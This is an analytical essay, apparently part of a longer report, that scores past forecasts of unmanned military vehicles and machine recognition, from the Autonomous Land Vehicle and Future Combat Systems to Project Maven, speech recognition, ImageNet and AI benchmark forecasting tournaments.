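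Another forecast was that the technology was nearly ready. Kent Kresa, who ran the aircraft maker Northrop Grumman, stated this most plainly when he wrote in *For Unmanned Systems, the Time Has Come* (Kresa, 2000) that "all we really need is determination". His company stood to sell the aircraft, which is a reason to treat his claim with caution but not to dismiss it. The claim was much better supported for aircraft than for ground vehicles, because Predator and Global Hawk were already flying, while ground robots had a short and discouraging record.

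### What ground robots could do

DARPA's first large attempt at a self-driving vehicle was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, part of its 1980s Strategic Computing programme, which also set goals for machine vision. The planners wanted a scout vehicle that could find its own way across open country at tens of kilometres an hour by the early 1990s. Martin Marietta, the contractor, built an eight-wheeled vehicle the size of a delivery van, with a video camera, a laser scanner and racks of computers.

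In its first demonstration, in 1985, DARPA's vehicle followed about one kilometre of road at about 3 km/h, slower than a person walks. By 1987 it could reach about 20 km/h, roughly six times as fast, on a longer stretch of the same test road. A planner who assumed the same rate of growth would have expected highway speeds by 1990, but the gain came on a road the engineers knew well. Off the road, the vehicle crossed about 600 metres of rough ground at about 3 km/h. Shadows and changes in the weather could still confuse the vision software, and DARPA wound the project down at the end of the decade.

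The National Research Council assessed the Army's position in a 2002 study, *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles*. The study considered four hypothetical machines, from easiest to hardest to build: a small remote-controlled robot that searches buildings and tunnels, a "donkey" that carries supplies behind a soldier or vehicle, an armed "wingman" that accompanies a crewed vehicle, and a team of robots that hunts for targets largely by itself. *Army Drones in Disarray* (2003) summarised the study as finding that the Army's efforts were uncoordinated and underfunded, and that unless this changed, the Army would not have working ground drones until the end of the decade.

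That single date for "working drones" was too late for the first machine and too early for the others. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan were using thousands of remote-controlled robots before 2010, mainly to inspect and destroy roadside bombs. No robotic wingman was in regular service at the end of the decade, and none is now.

In 2002 DARPA tried a different approach and announced a race for driverless vehicles, open to anyone. It cited the one-third target as a reason for holding the race.

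| Race | Course | Starters | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, March 2004 | 229 km of desert | 15 | 0 | About 12 km |
| Grand Challenge, October 2005 | 212 km of desert | 23 | 5, one of them over the time limit | Just under 7 hours |
| Urban Challenge, November 2007 | About 97 km of closed streets | 11 | 6 | Just over 4 hours |

The best vehicle in 2004, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered 5% of the course before it got stuck on an embankment. That result was a very poor guide to the race nineteen months later, when all but one of the 23 starters went further. By then the teams had a working idea of what had gone wrong, had tested in the desert for another year and a half, and had improved their software considerably, though computers had not become much faster. Stanley, Stanford University's winning car, used lasers to find smooth ground close by. It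 used camera images of that ground to learn what the road looked like that day, so it could recognise road much further ahead and drive faster.

The organisers also removed several hard parts of the problem. They gave the teams closely spaced satellite coordinates for the desert route, so the vehicles had to stay on a track and avoid obstacles but did not have to choose a way across country. The 2007 race added traffic on a disused air base in California, where the cars had to merge, park and take turns at junctions among other robots and about 50 cars with human drivers. But the teams had a digital map with the lanes and stop lines marked, and there were no pedestrians. Nobody shot at the vehicles, hid from them or jammed their satellite signals in any of the races, though a combat vehicle would have to expect all three. Carmakers later drew much of the confidence in their forecasts from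 the 2007 result, and the race conditions were closer to their task than to the military's.

### The combat drone, 1998–2006

The aircraft part of the target started from a stronger position, with a programme that began two years before the law. In 1998 DARPA and the Air Force announced a $125 million demonstration of an unmanned aircraft that would attack air defences. According to FlightGlobal, they planned a first flight in early 2001 and a weapons demonstration in 2002. Boeing's X-45A first flew in May 2002, about one year late, and dropped its first test weapon in 2004, about two years late.

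The programme's own timetable in 2000 could not have met the target. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2003), a review by the audit office of Congress, lists four successive plans:

| Plan made in | Product development starts | First deliveries | What the first aircraft must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2007 | 2011 | Attack air defences at known sites and mobile ones as they appear |
| 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | The same |
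| 2002 | 2003 | 2007 | Attack known sites only |
| Late 2002 | 2004 | 2007 | Attack known sites, jam radars and fly further |

Under the first plan, the Air Force would have received its first combat drone a year after it was supposed to have about 36. The Air Force wanted the aircraft sooner. The Office of the Secretary of Defense then accelerated the schedule further and, to compensate, postponed the hardest mission, attacking mobile air defences. But the Air Force added two new requirements in its place.

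GAO warned that asking for more capability in less time had made the programme less likely to deliver aircraft on schedule, within budget and with the expected performance. The contractor tracked 15 technologies and other features that the aircraft needed. Under the 2000 plan, all 15 would have been low-risk when product development began, whereas under the late 2002 plan most would still have been at medium or high risk. In early 2003 the Air Force and DARPA rated ten of them at medium risk, meaning a 30–70% chance of working as required in the first operational aircraft, and five at high risk, meaning less than 30%. If the 15 had been independent, the chance of all of them working would have been less than one in 10,000, even at the top of each range. They were not independent, and the remaining tests were meant to improve the odds, so the true chance was higher. Still, the calculation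 shows that a plan can be very unlikely to succeed even when each part looks achievable. The programme had completed 55 of its 160 planned demonstrations, and had not begun those in which several aircraft would work together with a high degree of autonomy.

The longer range also undid one of the main arguments for the aircraft. Boeing had designed the wings to be removable so that the Air Force could store the drones in crates for up to ten years, which was supposed to help make them at least 75% cheaper to operate than a crewed fighter. To fly further, the drones had to carry fuel in their wings, so the wings had to be fixed in place and the drones could no longer be stored in crates.

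By then the Air Force had lost interest in the smaller design. It considered the aircraft too small and, in preparing its 2004 budget, proposed to cut all funds beyond two prototypes already on contract. The Office of the Secretary of Defense rescued the work by merging it with a Navy project and choosing larger aircraft. GAO approved of the extra time but thought the joint programme would struggle to reconcile two services' requirements and keep both paying. That forecast was a good one, as the Pentagon dissolved the joint programme in February 2006 and left the Navy with a smaller effort of its own. That May, the congressional researcher O'Rourke (2006) judged in *Unmanned Vehicles for U.S. Naval Forces* that the Navy would "likely fall far short" of the target.

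### From strike aircraft to tanker and wingman

The Navy's successor was the X-47B, a tailless jet from Northrop Grumman. Paisley (2007), in *UAVs (Follow Up)*, doubted that a ship's crew would welcome a 20,000-pound unmanned jet, because one interruption in its control data at the edge of the deck could be disastrous. In July 2013 an X-47B landed on the carrier *George H. W. Bush* twice in one day. On a third approach it detected a fault in one of its navigation computers and diverted to an airfield ashore, as its designers intended. In 2015 an X-47B refuelled in flight.

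The Navy never armed the X-47B and built only two. Navy officers and members of Congress argued for years over whether the next aircraft should be a stealthy bomber or a cheaper scout. In 2016 the Navy chose neither and asked for a tanker. Boeing's MQ-25 Stingray is designed to refuel crewed fighters near the carrier, not to carry out strikes. This extends the fighters' range and frees others from refuelling duty. An early test aircraft passed fuel to a Navy jet in 2021. The Navy has postponed the MQ-25's planned entry into service from 2024 to 2027, and in late 2026 it is still in development.

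The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are closer to what Warner had in mind. The first prototypes of these unmanned jets, one from General Atomics and one from Anduril, flew in 2025. The jets are meant to fly with crewed fighters, at first mainly to carry air-to-air missiles. The Air Force has used a planning figure of about 1,000 aircraft. It expects to have them in operational service by the end of the decade. If it does, unmanned aircraft could become a large part of the fighter force about 20 years after the 2010 target date for aircraft, though Congress set that target for the deep-strike fleet.

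The Pentagon made another promise about that fleet in 2006. Its four-yearly defence review said 45% of the Air Force's future long-range bombers would be able to fly without a crew, according to The Vindicator's *U.S. MILITARY Robots take on warrior roles*. The review gave no date, so the promise can't be shown to have been broken. The Air Force is now flight testing its new bomber, the B-21, and intends to fly it with a crew.

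### Future Combat Systems

The ground-vehicle half of the target depended entirely on Future Combat Systems, because Congress counted only vehicles bought through that programme. The Army wanted to replace its heavy armour with lighter vehicles connected by a data network. Their crews were supposed to survive by seeing the enemy first. Alongside eight types of crewed vehicle, the plan included a small robot for searching buildings, an Armed Robotic Vehicle, and a wheeled carrier called the MULE that could haul equipment, clear mines or carry weapons.

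The Army started full development of Future Combat Systems in 2003, two years ahead of the date in the Science Board's study. A Congressional Research Service report (2006) included a section on what would happen if the programme became "cost-prohibitive". In 2007 the Army cut the Armed Robotic Vehicle, the most capable unmanned fighting vehicle in the plan, from the active programme to save money. Losing it made the one-third share doubtful eight years before the 2015 target.

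Robert Gates, the defense secretary, proposed cancelling the crewed vehicles in April 2009, and the Pentagon ended the whole Future Combat Systems programme that summer. He objected mainly to the crewed vehicles' designs rather than to the robots, because he thought the designs did not reflect the lessons of Iraq, where roadside bombs had killed many soldiers in lightly armoured vehicles and good information had not made up for thin armour. He also objected to the cost. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) gives the total cost of the major programmes that left the Pentagon's books with and without Future Combat Systems. The difference puts the programme's cost at about $131 billion, including some $40 billion of growth over earlier estimates.

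The Army continued a few of the robots as separate projects but had dropped the MULE by 2011. Arkin and Sukhatme (2015), in *Frontiers of Physically Intelligent Agents*, described the result as a gap in the development of ground robots. They blamed purchasing rules designed for tanks and planes as much as they blamed the technology. The technical problems they listed included varied terrain and changes of weather and season, which had also troubled the Autonomous Land Vehicle.

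In April 2014, the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, said the Army would fall well short of the 2015 goal, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. She called the goal "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too technically difficult. She added that ground robots had been useful for particular jobs, such as dealing with roadside bombs.

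### The Robotic Combat Vehicle and Ukraine

The Army tried again with the Robotic Combat Vehicle, originally planned in light, medium and heavy versions. In a 2020 trial in Colorado, soldiers in the back of modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlled converted troop carriers. Each robot had two soldiers, one to drive and one to operate the weapon and sensors. The robots could have kept those soldiers out of the line of fire, but they did not reduce the number of soldiers needed.

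Researchers at the time were cautious about how soon this would change. Margarita Konaev of Georgetown University told FedScoop that ground operations were especially difficult because situations new to the software keep arising in cities. She also doubted the promise that robots would give commanders less to think about, since someone lower in the chain of command would have to supervise the machines. Chris Lowrance, an Army officer working on automated systems, was more hopeful about recent progress in AI but agreed that the problem was "not solved".

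The Army dropped the heavy and medium versions, paid four companies to build prototypes of a single light vehicle, and then stopped the programme in 2025 as part of a wider reorganisation. Army leaders complained that a drone costing less than $1,000 could destroy a robot costing around $3 million. They turned to cheaper vehicles based on commercial parts and gave software firms small contracts to work on off-road driving.

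Cheap drones weakened the case for the American robot, but they have created a need for ground robots in Ukraine. Aerial drones watch the roads near the front so closely that driving a truck or carrying a stretcher there is often suicidal. Ukrainian units therefore use small tracked or wheeled robots to deliver ammunition and water and to bring back wounded soldiers. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had carried out an attack near Kharkiv using only ground robots and aerial drones. Some of the ground robots carried machine guns. The defence ministry planned to supply up to 15,000 ground robots in 2025.

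Nearly all of these machines have a remote operator, which Congress would have accepted in 2000. But Warner and the Army had imagined unmanned versions of armoured vehicles, and the first ground robots an army has used in large numbers near the enemy are closer to motorised carts. Most carry supplies, and they cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars instead of millions, so units can afford to lose them.

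### The outcome in numbers

| Vehicles counted | Unmanned share in the target year | Unmanned share in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-strike aircraft, as Congress defined them | 2010: 0 of 20 | 0 of 19 |
| Ground combat vehicles bought through Future Combat Systems | 2015: none bought, so no share exists | The same |
| All the Army's ground combat vehicles | 2015: 0% | 0%, leaving out prototypes |

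The crewed aircraft in the first row are all B-2s, because the Air Force retired its last F-117s from regular service in 2008. Ten unmanned aircraft would therefore have been enough to make up a third of the fleet in 2010, although Congress had asked for at least 30. The count covers only aircraft the Air Force has acknowledged. It excludes the armed Predators and Reapers that were striking targets in Afghanistan in 2010, because they could not survive against working air defences. The last row leaves out bomb-disposal robots, which are not combat vehicles. The Army came closest to fielding an unmanned combat vehicle in 2007, when it sent three small robots with machine guns to Iraq, but it apparently never fired them in combat.

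If the targets are scored as forecasts, the one for aircraft was at least 16 years too early on a ten-year horizon, and the one for ground vehicles was at least 11 years too early on a fifteen-year horizon. Both count as misses under the 30% rule, which would have extended the deadlines only to 2013 and the middle of 2019.

Whether the target was met depends on which aircraft are included. The Congressional Research Service counted nearly 7,500 drones in 2010, about 41% of all the Pentagon's aircraft. If Warner had asked for one-third of all military aircraft, by number, the services would have met his target on time, mostly with hand-launched Ravens that weigh about two kilograms. That would have been a poor measure of what he wanted, but it shows that the Pentagon's planners were far too pessimistic about small drones in the same years that his target was too optimistic about another kind.

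### Whether the technology or the customers failed

The air target failed mainly because the services kept changing their minds about what they wanted. Engineers solved most of the problems that looked hardest in 2000. A pair of X-45s divided up a simulated attack in 2005, and the X-47B did what Paisley had feared it could not. But the Air Force asked for a larger aircraft and then spent its money on other things, and the Navy switched its plans from a bomber to a tanker. A forecaster who looked only at the technology would have missed these decisions about budgets and missions.

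Steadier customers might not have met the date either. The first plan had deliveries starting in 2011, at a pace the programme considered safe. None of the demonstrators ever had to find and destroy a real air defence system that was trying to shoot it down. With constant requirements and full funding, a small squadron in the early or middle 2010s seems plausible, but that would still have been too late for the 2010 target.

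Technology explains more of the failure with ground vehicles, although less than the Grand Challenge results might suggest. The law did not require vehicles that drive themselves, and the Army had already used remote-controlled tanks to clear mines in the Balkans. But a remotely driven combat vehicle needs a constant video link that an enemy can jam and hills can block, its operators see less than a crew would, and it does not reduce the number of soldiers required. Only autonomy would have made a fleet of such vehicles attractive, and off-road autonomy was not good enough in 2009 or 2015. Gates's decision to end Future Combat Systems ruled out meeting the target early on, but if he had continued the program, the Army would probably have bought its crewed vehicles first and postponed the robots, as it had begun to do in 2007.

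The Robotic Combat Vehicle is harder to classify. Its immediate problem was its price, which mattered only because cheap drones had changed the battlefield. The Army might have paid more for a robot that needed less supervision.

### The case that the target still helped

Warner wanted to push the services to move faster than they otherwise would have. Soon after his announcement, in May 2000, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2000) reported that it had added $246.3 million to speed up work on remotely controlled combat aircraft and ground vehicles. Congress was still using the target to press for unmanned systems in 2006, when the committee proposed making the Pentagon prefer them in new programmes and certify, before developing a crewed system, that an unmanned one could not do the job. Congress passed a version of this policy later that year.

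The strongest evidence that the target had an effect is the Grand Challenge, which DARPA justified partly by citing it. Arkin and Sukhatme credit the races with major advances in civilian self-driving cars. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team in 2005, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and hired Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007. If the target helped to bring about the races, its largest effect may have been on the development of self-driving taxis.

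There are good reasons to discount the target's influence. DARPA had started on the combat drone before Warner spoke, and in 1999 Congress had given the agency the power to award prizes, so a race might well have happened without him. Soldiers got robots far more because of roadside bombs in Iraq than because of the law. Pressure for early results can also do damage. GAO found that bringing the combat drone forward by three years made it less likely to arrive on time, though it attributed the acceleration to the Air Force and the Office of the Secretary of Defense and did not blame the target. On balance, the target probably brought some money and attention forward, but nobody can say by how many years, because no comparable country or service went without one.

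Congress is again pushing the military toward unmanned systems, this time with more money and no percentage target. The Army asked for $726 million for small drones in its 2026 budget, plus $56 million to develop them, compared with $98.4 million in total the year before, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America’s Military Buying in 2026?*. In June 2026, Warner's old committee proposed to allow a separate combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems under a four-star general. A staff member told reporters that Ukraine's creation of a drone service had partly inspired the idea, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026).

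## Forecasts of machine recognition

Unmanned vehicles from the 1980s onward had to recognise roads, obstacles and targets, unless a person did it for them over a radio link. In 1983 DARPA published a document with dates for when machines would be able to do this and when they would understand speech. The speech dates were quite accurate, but the final vision date was decades too early.

### DARPA's goals for vision and speech

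DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) was the plan for a research programme that the agency expected to cost about $600 million in its first five years. It contains four dated goals for vision and four for speech.

| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Recognise simple terrain with crude objects | 100 words from one known speaker, in severe noise |
| 1988 | Match landmarks with a map in simple terrain | Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, adapting to each speaker, in low noise |
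| 1989 | – | Connected speech from 200 words, any speaker, in severe noise |
| 1990 | Match landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | – |
| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment | Sentences from 10,000 words, any speaker, in moderate noise |

DARPA chose its benchmarks to suit three military projects, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. The Autonomous Land Vehicle needed vision. A fighter pilot's assistant had to recognize a small spoken vocabulary in noise of up to 115 decibels, and a fleet commander's planning system had to recognize a large one in a quieter room.

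The planners estimated the computing power each task would require, much as the Pentagon's drone planners did two decades later. One example was an experimental robot that needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved along a corridor. It would have needed a computer about 1,000 times faster to move at walking pace and, by the same calculation, 15,000 times faster to reach the 60 km/h DARPA wanted from its land vehicle. Open country is also harder to interpret than a corridor. DARPA put the long-term requirement for vehicle vision at one trillion operations per second. Earlier AI projects had failed to deliver, as War on the Rocks recounts, but the programme's founders believed that many processors working in parallel would provide the missing speed.

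Graphics cards costing a few hundred dollars reached a trillion operations per second in 2008, but no program that ran on them could have scouted unfamiliar terrain. For speech, by contrast, DARPA overestimated the computing power needed. It thought that recognising 10,000 words from any speaker would take about 20 billion instructions per second. In 1997 Dragon Systems sold a dictation program with a larger vocabulary that ran on an ordinary PC with roughly 1% of that speed, though each user had to train it first and wear a headset.

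The vision goals are hard to score because DARPA set no error rates for them. The Autonomous Land Vehicle was following roads by 1987, which arguably meets the goal for 1986. DARPA wound down the vehicle project before the 1992 goal fell due. A reasonable date for meeting that goal is 2017, when the Pentagon's Project Maven began using software to find objects in reconnaissance video. Even if Maven counts, the forecast, made nine years ahead, was 25 years too early.

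One possible explanation is that researchers could test speech recognisers on fixed sets of recordings, whereas a scout vehicle has to cope with whatever it meets. Forecasters may tend to underestimate how fast average scores on a fixed test will rise, and to expect reliable recognition in open conditions too soon. Military target recognition is an extreme case because the enemy tries to hide the targets.

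### How automatic target recognition works

DARPA expected its vision research to help cruise missiles find their targets and to guide weapons that need no help after launch. Similar hopes appear in the defence literature of the 1990s. Three of the five sources Kott and Perconti collected include the forecast that by about 2020 swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy numerous ground targets, which would require finding them first.

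Suppose an aircraft is using radar to look for tanks. The ATR software begins by correcting the image for known distortions. A detector then compares the brightness of each small patch, x, with the ground around it, and raises an alarm if

x > μ + kσ

Here μ is the average brightness of the surrounding ground, σ is its standard deviation, and the designers choose k to balance missed tanks against false alarms. The threshold rises over ground whose brightness varies a lot, so the false-alarm rate should stay about the same everywhere. Tanks reflect radar strongly and stand out, but so do fences, parked trucks and the corners of buildings, which engineers call clutter.

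The next stage discards alarms that have the wrong size or shape for a vehicle. A classifier then compares the remaining ones with stored examples. A vehicle's radar image changes with the viewing angle, so a designer who stores one template for every five degrees needs 72 for each type of vehicle, or 720 for ten types. Turning the turret or strapping fuel drums to the hull also changes the image. Most newer systems use neural networks, which learn the differences from labelled images, but the training images still have to cover the conditions in which the system will operate. Finally, the software reports a type and a confidence level. It should also be able to report that a vehicle matches none of the types it was built to recognize.

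Losses add up along the way. If four stages each keep 95% of the real targets, only 81% of them get through.

### Laboratory rates and field rates

The best-known public test of radar automatic target recognition (ATR) comes from MSTAR, a programme that DARPA and the Air Force ran in the 1990s. The standard version has ten types of vehicle. Researchers train their software on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Good classifiers have scored above 95% for many years, and neural networks have passed 99%. When the test images are taken at 45 degrees instead, many methods fall to roughly 60–75%, even though they usually have to distinguish only three types of vehicle.

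The laboratory figures also leave out most of the search. In the MSTAR test, someone has already found each vehicle and cropped the image around it, so the software cannot raise a false alarm over an empty field. Researchers have also shown that a classifier can partly tell the vehicle types apart from the ground next to them, because vehicles of one type often stood in the same place.

If a field system searches A square kilometres containing n targets, with a detection rate of d and f false alarms per square kilometre, the share of its reports that are real is

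dn / (dn + fA)

If there are ten tanks in 1,000 square kilometres and the system detects nine of them, it can raise no more than nine false alarms for at least half of its reports to be real. That is one false alarm per 111 square kilometres, including all the farms, roads and villages.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described how a change of viewing angle had affected an experimental target-recognition program. Its developers had trained it on images of a single missile seen from an oblique angle. When they gave it images of several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence level was 90%. The overconfidence was more dangerous than the low accuracy, because an operator who knew the true accuracy could have ignored the program.

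Enemies also change their behaviour to defeat the software. The 1983 plan describes a recent war in which a computer-controlled radar was supposed to follow attacking aircraft through any manoeuvre. The other side owned the same radar and worked out that its pilots could defeat it by approaching in groups of four and then splitting up in four directions. The radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it had lost all four aircraft, and reprogramming it took several days. Forty years later, the defence analyst Paul Scharre described a DARPA trial in which eight US Marines tried to approach a robot with a camera that had learned to detect people. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. All eight reached the robot undetected.

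Some recognition systems did enter service when their designers limited the task. The Longbow radar on the Apache helicopter, in use since 1998, sorts vehicles into broad classes such as tracked, wheeled and air defence. Britain's Brimstone missile entered service in 2005 with a radar that could find armoured vehicles by itself within an area set by the crew, but could not tell whose vehicles they were or who was standing next to them. In Afghanistan, the air force needed to know exactly which vehicle a missile would hit, so it added a laser seeker that let a person choose the target.

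### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to help analysts who could not keep up with the video from its drones. The software was supposed to find 38 classes of object, such as vehicles and people. In July the project's head, Colonel Drew Cukor, said the software would be in a war zone by the end of the year, and in December units in the Middle East began to use it. His forecast about recognition in open conditions was accurate, but it covered only the software's use, and he did not promise a detection rate.

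The most detailed public figures on Maven's accuracy come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report about the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers there correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The report gave no false-alarm rate, so these figures do not show how much of an analyst's time the software would waste.

Maven's use has nonetheless grown quickly. In May 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of the project, said Maven had more than 20,000 active users. That month the Pentagon also raised the spending limit on Maven's main software contract to about $1.3 billion. These numbers are poor evidence of accurate recognition, because by then Maven was also combining reports from many sensors on one map and passing targets to weapons crews. Those functions can save time even if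 people have to correct the labels.

Cukor also hoped that an analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, a forecast that may have been too cautious. In 2024 researchers at Georgetown University reported that the 18th Airborne Corps could match the output of an efficient targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of 2,000. That comparison was between exercises and a real war, and it covered the whole targeting process rather than one analyst's task, so the improvement in recognition alone was surely much smaller than a hundredfold.

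### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The software that guides drones despite jamming in Ukraine relies on machine vision. The pilot marks a target, and the software finds the same pattern in each frame and steers towards it. Most of these systems only have to follow something a person has already recognised, which is far easier than searching a landscape for it.

In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units flying small attack drones hit their targets 30–50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%. He predicted that AI could raise the rate to about 80%. Eight months later Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported that AI had raised the success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that units often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

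If Bondar's figures are typical, the official's forecast came true very quickly. However, those figures do not come from a controlled trial, and the hit rate depends on which flights are counted. Jakub Jajcay, a foreign volunteer who flew drones without such guidance, wrote in 2025 that 43% of his team's flights hit the intended target. The rate fell to 20–30% when he included missions the team had to refuse, for example because of the weather. A maker of guidance software could report a higher rate by counting only flights in which the pilot had already locked on to a target.

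Both sides are also working on drones that search for targets themselves. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian model, the V2U, which carries a commercial Nvidia computer to do this. Evidence on how often such drones choose the right target is much weaker than evidence on guidance, because a wreck shows what the drone hit but not what it misidentified or flew past.

### Speech recognition

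In 1971, DARPA, then called ARPA, set unusually precise targets in its first goals for speech understanding. Within five years, a system should understand connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. The system could take some time to adapt to each speaker, and the sentences could follow an artificial grammar.

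In 1976 Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the targets. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, worked with five speakers and misinterpreted about 5% of sentences. Three other systems finished the programme with success rates of roughly 24–74%. Harpy's designers had turned the grammar into a network of all the sentences a user was allowed to say, and the program looked for the path that best matched the sound. At each point in a sentence, it had about 33 possible words to choose from on average. The forecast had come true as written, but because Harpy accepted only the sentences in its network, a commander could not have talked to it in ordinary English. ARPA decided against funding a second five-year programme.

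Sphinx, a later Carnegie Mellon system with a vocabulary of 997 words, was more accurate when a grammar limited which words could come next. It recognised 96% of words when the grammar allowed about 20 choices at each point, 94% when it allowed about 60, and 71% without a grammar. These 1988 results met DARPA's goal for that year and exceeded it in one respect, because Sphinx worked with speakers it had not been trained on.

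DARPA's goal for 1992 was met almost on time, if laboratory tests count. By 1993 the best systems, with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, could transcribe newspaper sentences read aloud by unfamiliar speakers and got slightly more than one word in ten wrong. That falls within the 30% window, which extends to late 1994. But the speakers sat in quiet rooms, and the computers usually took much longer to transcribe the sentences than the speakers took to read them. Dragon's real-time program came out after the window closed. DARPA's *Breakthrough Technologies* (2015) lists automated voice recognition among the results of the agency's work, alongside the internet and stealth aircraft.

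Since the 1980s, researchers have mostly measured progress by the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate of a speech recognizer is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words actually spoken. The rate on recorded telephone conversations improved slowly in the 2000s. In 2011 a team at Microsoft replaced part of a standard system with a deep neural network, which has many layers, and cut the rate on one test of such conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. By 2016 Microsoft had reached 5.9% on another widely used set of calls, about the same as professional transcribers. A forecast that extended the trend of the 2000s would have been far too pessimistic.

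Speech recognition was much less accurate in noisy rooms. For a 2018 competition, researchers recorded dinner parties in people's homes with microphones placed around the room. The best system got about 46% of the words wrong, two years after machines had matched people at transcribing telephone calls.

People in the technology industry made bolder forecasts about how much speech recognition would be used. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had founded a speech recognition company, wrote in 1999 that most text would be dictated to machines by 2009. Bill Gates of Microsoft said in 2008 that within five years people would do more internet searches by voice than by typing. In 2014 Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, expected at least half of searches to be made by voice or image in five years. All three forecasts were too optimistic, and Ng's failed even though accuracy rose very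 quickly in those five years. Many people can type a search faster than they can say it, or don't want to speak to a phone on a train.

### Image recognition after 2012

ImageNet was an annual competition in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The best entry had an error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto had an error of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the next best entry.

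A straight line through the first two results would have given an error rate of 23.4% for 2012 and 5.1% around 2020. A person who practised the task and then tested himself on it had an error rate of 5.1%. The winning program of 2015 had an error rate of 3.6%. Neural networks were an old idea, but the Toronto team had far more labelled photographs than earlier researchers and trained its network on two graphics cards made for computer games.

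Few people had published dated forecasts of the ImageNet error rate, so the claim that its fall surprised researchers rests mostly on what they said afterwards. Some written evidence suggests that outsiders expected slower progress. In September 2014, the cartoonist Randall Munroe drew a programmer who asks for a research team and five years to build software that can tell whether a photograph shows a bird. A month later, the photo site Flickr released a program that could do this.

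Accuracy on ImageNet was a poor predictor of accuracy on other photographs. In 2019 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collected new test photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and most programs were 11–14 percentage points less accurate on them. Another group photographed household objects lying on their sides, in unexpected rooms and from unusual angles, and accuracy fell by 40–45 points.

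### Forecasts with probabilities

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate forecasts. Entrants predicted the best published score on four tests in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the tests concern recognition. In one, a program identifies the action in short video clips, such as pushing something from left to right. The other measures how well a program classifies small images after an attacker has slightly altered the pixels to fool it. The remaining tests are MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions at school, university and professional level.

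| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| Specialist knowledge (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Images altered by an attacker | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The first two results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Better language models raised both scores, so the tests were not independent. If they had been, well-calibrated forecasters would have had two or more such misses in four only about 5% of the time. The platform limited how wide a range people could enter, and the prizes came to only about $80 per person for each test over four years. Steinhardt did not think the range limit or the small prizes explained the miss on mathematics. He had separately paid an experienced forecasting group for a prediction about 2026, and the June 2022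 score was already near the 75th percentile of that prediction.

The size of that miss also depended on timing, because Google published the 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. The best score in the contest a year earlier had been 6.9%. Even if Google had published a day later, the original forecast for June 2023 would still have been too low, at 21% against a result of 69.6%.

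In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts of the 2023 scores with his own. The mathematics result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he was close on both. The crowd on the public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had updated their predictions in 2022 but still badly underestimated MMLU.

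In the same year as the first results, 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record on other questions, took part in a tournament on risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to outcomes that later occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
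| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible. The forecasters underestimated progress there, but they overestimated it in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

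### Benchmark forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. AI Digest surveyed 421 people on what the best scores would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Score when the survey began | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
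| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
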